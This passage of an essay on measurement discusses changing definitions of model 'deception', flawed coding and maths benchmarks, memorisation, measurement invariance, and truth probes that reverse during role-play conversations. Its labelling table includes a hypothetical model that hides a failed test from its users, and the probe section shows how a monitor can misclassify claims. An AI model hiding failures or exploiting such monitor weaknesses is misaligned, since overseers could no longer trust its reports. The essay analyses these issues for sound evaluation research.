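The narrower definition removes 20 replies, the better monitor finds 10 more, and the new model produces 40 fewer. A chart of the published figures would show only the total fall of 50, which most readers would attribute to the new model.

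Subtracting 60 from 80 gives the effect of the new definition only if both definitions are attempts to count the same thing. Some philosophers of science would deny that they are.

### Mass before and after Einstein

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and Paul Feyerabend, in an essay of the same year, argued that scientific terms change their meaning when one theory replaces another. For example, Kuhn noted that Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's can be converted into energy. Physicists can measure both in the same way at low speeds, but Kuhn denied that they are therefore the same quantity. Feyerabend later added that Newton's mass is a property of a body alone, while Einstein's can depend on how the body moves relative to an observer. Both called such theories incommensurable, because no neutral vocabulary can express the claims of both theories.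 Kuhn eventually limited this to small groups of terms that scientists define together, which leaves plenty of shared language for comparing theories.

Israel Scheffler replied in 1967 that two theories can conflict as long as their terms refer to the same things, even if the terms differ in meaning. People who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth disagreed with Copernicus about the same Sun. The causal theory of reference supports this reply, since under that theory a word can keep its reference while beliefs change.

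With mass, however, it isn't obvious which of two quantities in relativity Newton was referring to. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c the speed of light, so at 60% of the speed of light it is 1.25 times the rest mass. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass doesn't depend on velocity. In Einstein's theory, neither quantity fits both beliefs. Relativistic mass times velocity gives the momentum, but relativistic mass depends on velocity. Rest mass doesn't, but multiplying it by velocity gives too small a momentum.

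Hartry Field concluded in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to relativistic mass and partly to rest mass. On his account, a sentence containing the word is true if it holds for both quantities, false if it fails for both, and otherwise neither. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true, while "momentum is mass times velocity" is neither. Physicists today usually mean rest mass by "mass", but that is weak evidence that Newton did too, since he had no reason to distinguish the two.

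### When "deception" splits in two

Suppose that in all of a lab's training conversations, the prompt tells the model to be frank. Every reply that the lab labels "deceptive" breaks this instruction and is meant to mislead, and every reply that it labels "honest" does neither. Later research then finds that breaking an instruction and intending to mislead are separate things inside the model. The case is hypothetical, but von Klinski and colleagues suggest why real models might link dishonesty with non-compliance. Developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest statement also breaks a rule. (Their experiments didn't test intent.)

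Field's rule gives these verdicts on the lab's old sentence "This reply is deceptive":

| Reply | Breaks an instruction | Intended to mislead | The old sentence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be frank, the model hides a failed test | Yes | Yes | True |
| Told to be frank, it reports the failure | No | No | False |
| Told to bluff in a negotiation, it bluffs | No | Yes | Neither |
| Told to use square brackets, it gives the right answer in round ones | Yes | No | Neither |

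The rule also applies to statistics. Suppose the lab rechecks 1,000 old replies and finds 20 that only break an instruction, 60 that are only meant to mislead and 20 that do both. Then 4% break an instruction and 8% are meant to mislead. An old statement that fewer than 5% of replies were deceptive is now neither true nor false, but "fewer than 10%" is true under either meaning. The lab can use this check to decide which of its old claims to keep.

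A follower of Kuhn would say that the old and new labels express different concepts, so the old rate can't be too high or too low as an estimate of the new one. That seems too strong if the lab had published a definition in terms of intent. In that case its word referred to intent all along, as in Scheffler's reply, and some of its labels were mistakes. If the lab had only pointed to examples, nothing in its practice favoured intent over non-compliance, and Field's account fits better. The lab's instructions to its labellers would be the best evidence of which case it was. On all three views, the lab can apply the new definition to the old replies if it kept them.

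### Broken questions in two benchmarks

An instrument can change while the construct stays the same, as when a benchmark's makers discover faults in it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a problem description and the project's code, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

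The audit covered 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out, such as repairs to three faults when only one is described. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

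The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that o3 failed, and those were more likely to be broken. The audit found about 82 broken problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody audited.

Flaws like these lower scores, but OpenAI also found evidence that models remembered some of the fixes, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly suggested that this parameter might have appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of it for some problems. A model could therefore pass partly from memory,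 or fail despite giving a correct solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation to use it. AI agents, with a final human check, counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and engineers counted 249. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

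FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, went through a larger revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Such errors can mislead. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier repair to a public problem that had been worded incorrectly. Several models had given the right answer to the problem as it was worded.

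### What becomes of the old scores

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 items are impossible to pass because their tests or recorded answers are wrong, and a model passes 60. Its score on the 80 valid items is 60/80, or 75%. In general, if the raw score is s and the share of impossible items is u, the score on the valid items is s/(1 − u).

This correction assumes that the model never passes a broken item. If 8 of its 60 passes were on broken items, because it remembered answers that the faulty tests accept, it solved 52 of the 80 valid items, or 65%.

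This assumption can't hold for SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3%. This is partly because some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The agents' review called 27.4% of the benchmark broken, including 4.1% with this problem. If only the other 23.3% were impossible, the maximum score would still be 76.7%. Unless the review wrongly called some tasks broken, models must also have passed tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions left out a requirement, by guessing or by remembering the original code.

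The simple correction works better for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, in the original version. Epoch later corrected or removed about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. If the model couldn't pass any of those problems, the formula gives scores of 87% and 61% on the valid ones. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists 82.5% and 58.5% for the same model on the corrected version. The agreement may be partly luck, since the runs may have used different settings and the corrected problems may not be as hard as the ones that were right from the start.

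The old 50% is still a correct reading, because the model did give the expected answer to half of the problems. But it no longer supports the conclusion that the model could solve about half of problems of this kind. Plotting the old 50% next to a newer model's score on the corrected version would overstate the newer model's lead by about 32 points.

Trends within one version of a test are less affected. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the models or the ratios between their scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, says that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar.

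The shape of a trend can still be wrong. If 20% of the items are impossible, a rise from 60% to 76% on the whole test is a rise from 75% to 95% on the valid items. In the log odds of the Rasch model, the gain is 1.85 when calculated from the valid items and 0.75 when calculated from all of them, so progress appears to slow as models approach the test's 80% limit.

Repeated attempts can give the same false impression. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* looked for the limit of an earlier generation of models, and found that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch may have been right about those models, but faulty problems would produce a similar plateau, because extra attempts don't help when the recorded answer is wrong.

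### The same test in a different generation

A test can also stay the same while the people taking it change. Equal scores then mean equal ability across generations only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that people of the same ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their generation. Formally, p(x | θ, g) = p(x | θ), where x is the score, θ the ability and g the group or generation.

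IQ tests are the best-known case where this fails. James Flynn showed in 1984 that Americans' scores had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, and he later found large gains in many other countries. This rise, now called the Flynn effect, is easy to miss because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. Taken at face value, the rise means that the average American of 1932 would have scored about 86 by 1978 standards.

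To check whether a rise in ability can explain such gains, psychologists add a term to the one-factor model:

xⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼθ + εⱼ

The intercept νⱼ is the average score on subtest j among people whose ability is zero. If ability rises by d and nothing else changes, the average on subtest j rises by λⱼd, so subtests with larger loadings should show larger gains. With loadings of 2, 3 and 4 and a rise of 1, the gains should be 2, 3 and 4 points. If the actual gains are 6, 3 and 1, the loadings or the intercepts have changed, and people with the same ability now get different scores than before.

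Actual gains are very uneven. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn reported that American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on a subtest where they say what two things have in common, but only about 2 points on arithmetic. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested invariance directly in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (2004), using five sets of data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and found that the tests weren't invariant across generations in any of them. So the gains can't all come from an increase in the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure. Some may come from changes in how people take tests, such as a greater willingness to guess. The abilities may well have risen too, but we can't tell by how much from the rise in scores.

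GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely passes show the same kind of failure. An equally skilled model that had never seen the release notes would probably have missed the "edit_only" parameter, so the problem is easier for one generation of models than for another at the same level of skill.

Comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has and hasn't seen can show whether the developer had an unfair advantage. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI, has access to the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they go in opposite directions, so there is no sign of an unfair advantage. However, Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so the comparison there would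 miss a small advantage.

### People and language models on one test

Invariance matters even more when researchers give a language model a test designed for people. In *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023), Florian Dorner, Tom Sühr and colleagues studied personality questionnaires, which include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Language models often agreed with both. When the researchers prompted models to simulate different personalities, the answers didn't separate into the five factors that psychologists find in people.

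With reversed items, the same score can then mean different things. A test might ask for agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I am outgoing" and "I am shy", and reverse the second answer. A person who is neither might answer 3 to both, for an average of 3. A model that answers 5 to both also averages 3, because its second answer becomes 1. Its score matches that of a moderate person, but its answers show only that it tends to agree.

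Sanne Peereboom and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024), which compared the structure of people's and models' answers to two personality questionnaires. They suggest that the traits these questionnaires measure in people may not exist in language models. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may answer more consistently. But consistency alone wouldn't establish invariance, since a model can learn from its training text which answers go together.

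Personality questionnaires are easy to criticize because models have been trained to be agreeable. But the study by Ilić and Gignac, in which a theory of human abilities didn't fit the scores of 591 language models, suggests that ability tests have the same problem. If loadings differ between people and models, a model with a human-level score on a reasoning test may lack other abilities that a person with the same score would have.

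### A direction that reverses during a conversation

With probes, the measured system can change within minutes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on yes-no questions with known answers and applied it, unchanged, at successive points in a conversation. At each point they added a question with its factual answer, then the same question with the other answer, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Their summary is the margin:

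margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's total before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed when a user told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day". After a few examples of opposite answers, the margin was negative. The researchers suspected that the probe tracked which answer the situation called for, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data and used the new probe from then on.

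They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but turned negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Gemma's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A conversation that Gemma itself had taken part in gave similar results. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one.

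The probe's weights w stayed the same throughout, so even a frozen probe can give a misleading result. What the direction represents is less clear. It may represent "factual", and the model may treat claims about its consciousness as factual while it plays this role. Or it may always have represented "what the present role would assert", which matches the facts as long as the role is a helpful assistant. Both readings predict what happened, since a character who claims to be a god can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

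Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains the results better than a change of belief. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin went back and forth as the speaker changed. It moved much less after science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction. They acknowledge that they tested few conversations, that asking the question may affect the model, and that recording activations after the answer gives no direct evidence that the model uses the direction.

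A developer can't guard against such reversals by checking the probe with a few general-knowledge questions during a conversation, because in these conversations the probe would have passed that check while misclassifying the claims under discussion. The check has to use questions about the topic itself, and people don't agree on the answers to questions about consciousness. The training data that von Klinski and colleagues designed might make a probe more robust, but they tested it only on single questions and left long conversations to future work.

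### Keeping a series comparable

The most direct way to connect old results with new ones is to run the old models on the new test. After correcting the wording of one FrontierMath problem, Epoch AI gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, adjusted the scores, and updated the benchmark to version 1.1.4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Leaving out the weaker models assumes that they would have failed it. Rerunning also assumes that the old models are still available and run with the same harness and settings as before. If only the answer key was wrong, Epoch can regrade the stored answers without rerunning the models.

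When old AI models are no longer available, shared items can link a new test to the old one. Psychologists call these anchor items. Suppose both tests follow the Rasch model, and each has its own zero point. If the anchor items have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one, we add 0.6 to every new value, so an AI model with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale gets 2.6 on the old one. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is similar (°F = °C × 9/5 + 32). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such scales interval scales, because one can shift or stretch them without losing information. In general, no such formula converts raw percentages on one test to raw percentages on another.

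Anchor items have to be as hard for new models as they were for old ones of the same ability. Suppose new models saw the anchors in training, so the anchors look 0.5 easier than they should and average −0.1 on the new scale. The shift is then 1.1 instead of 0.6, and the model scores 3.1 instead of 2.6, even if it saw none of the other items. Evaluators therefore have to keep the anchors secret for years while still using them. Checking each anchor separately gives some warning, since one that has suddenly become much easier relative to the rest has probably leaked.

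For probes, the equivalent is to freeze the weights, which works only if the direction keeps its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues' results put this in doubt even within one conversation. Freezing the weights is also possible only between closely related models, such as successive versions of one model with some further training. If two models were trained separately, there is no reason to expect the 17th number in an activation to play the same role in both, so the old weights are useless. A developer can then only refit the probe using the same recipe of training texts, labels and fitting method, and has to assume that the recipe picks out the same property in both models. Von Klinski and colleagues' results for Llama and Gemma show that it may not. Where both methods are possible, reporting frozen and refitted scores together, as Jayabahu advises, helps to show which assumption has failed.

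None of these methods helps when the definition changes. A lab can then give its labels version numbers and apply both the old and new definitions to the same sample of replies. When American health statisticians adopted a new international classification of causes of death in 1999, for example, they coded deaths from 1996 under both the old and new rules. The new rules attributed about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia, a drop that would have looked like medical progress without the double coding.

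The ratio from such a sample applies to other years only if the mix of cases stays about the same. In the example with 1,000 replies, 40 broke an instruction and 80 were meant to mislead, a ratio of 1 to 2. If a later model obeys every instruction but still bluffs when told to, the count of broken instructions falls to zero, and doubling it would wrongly give zero intended deceptions. The lab would have to apply both definitions to a new sample for each model, which it can do only if it keeps the replies and not just the old labels.
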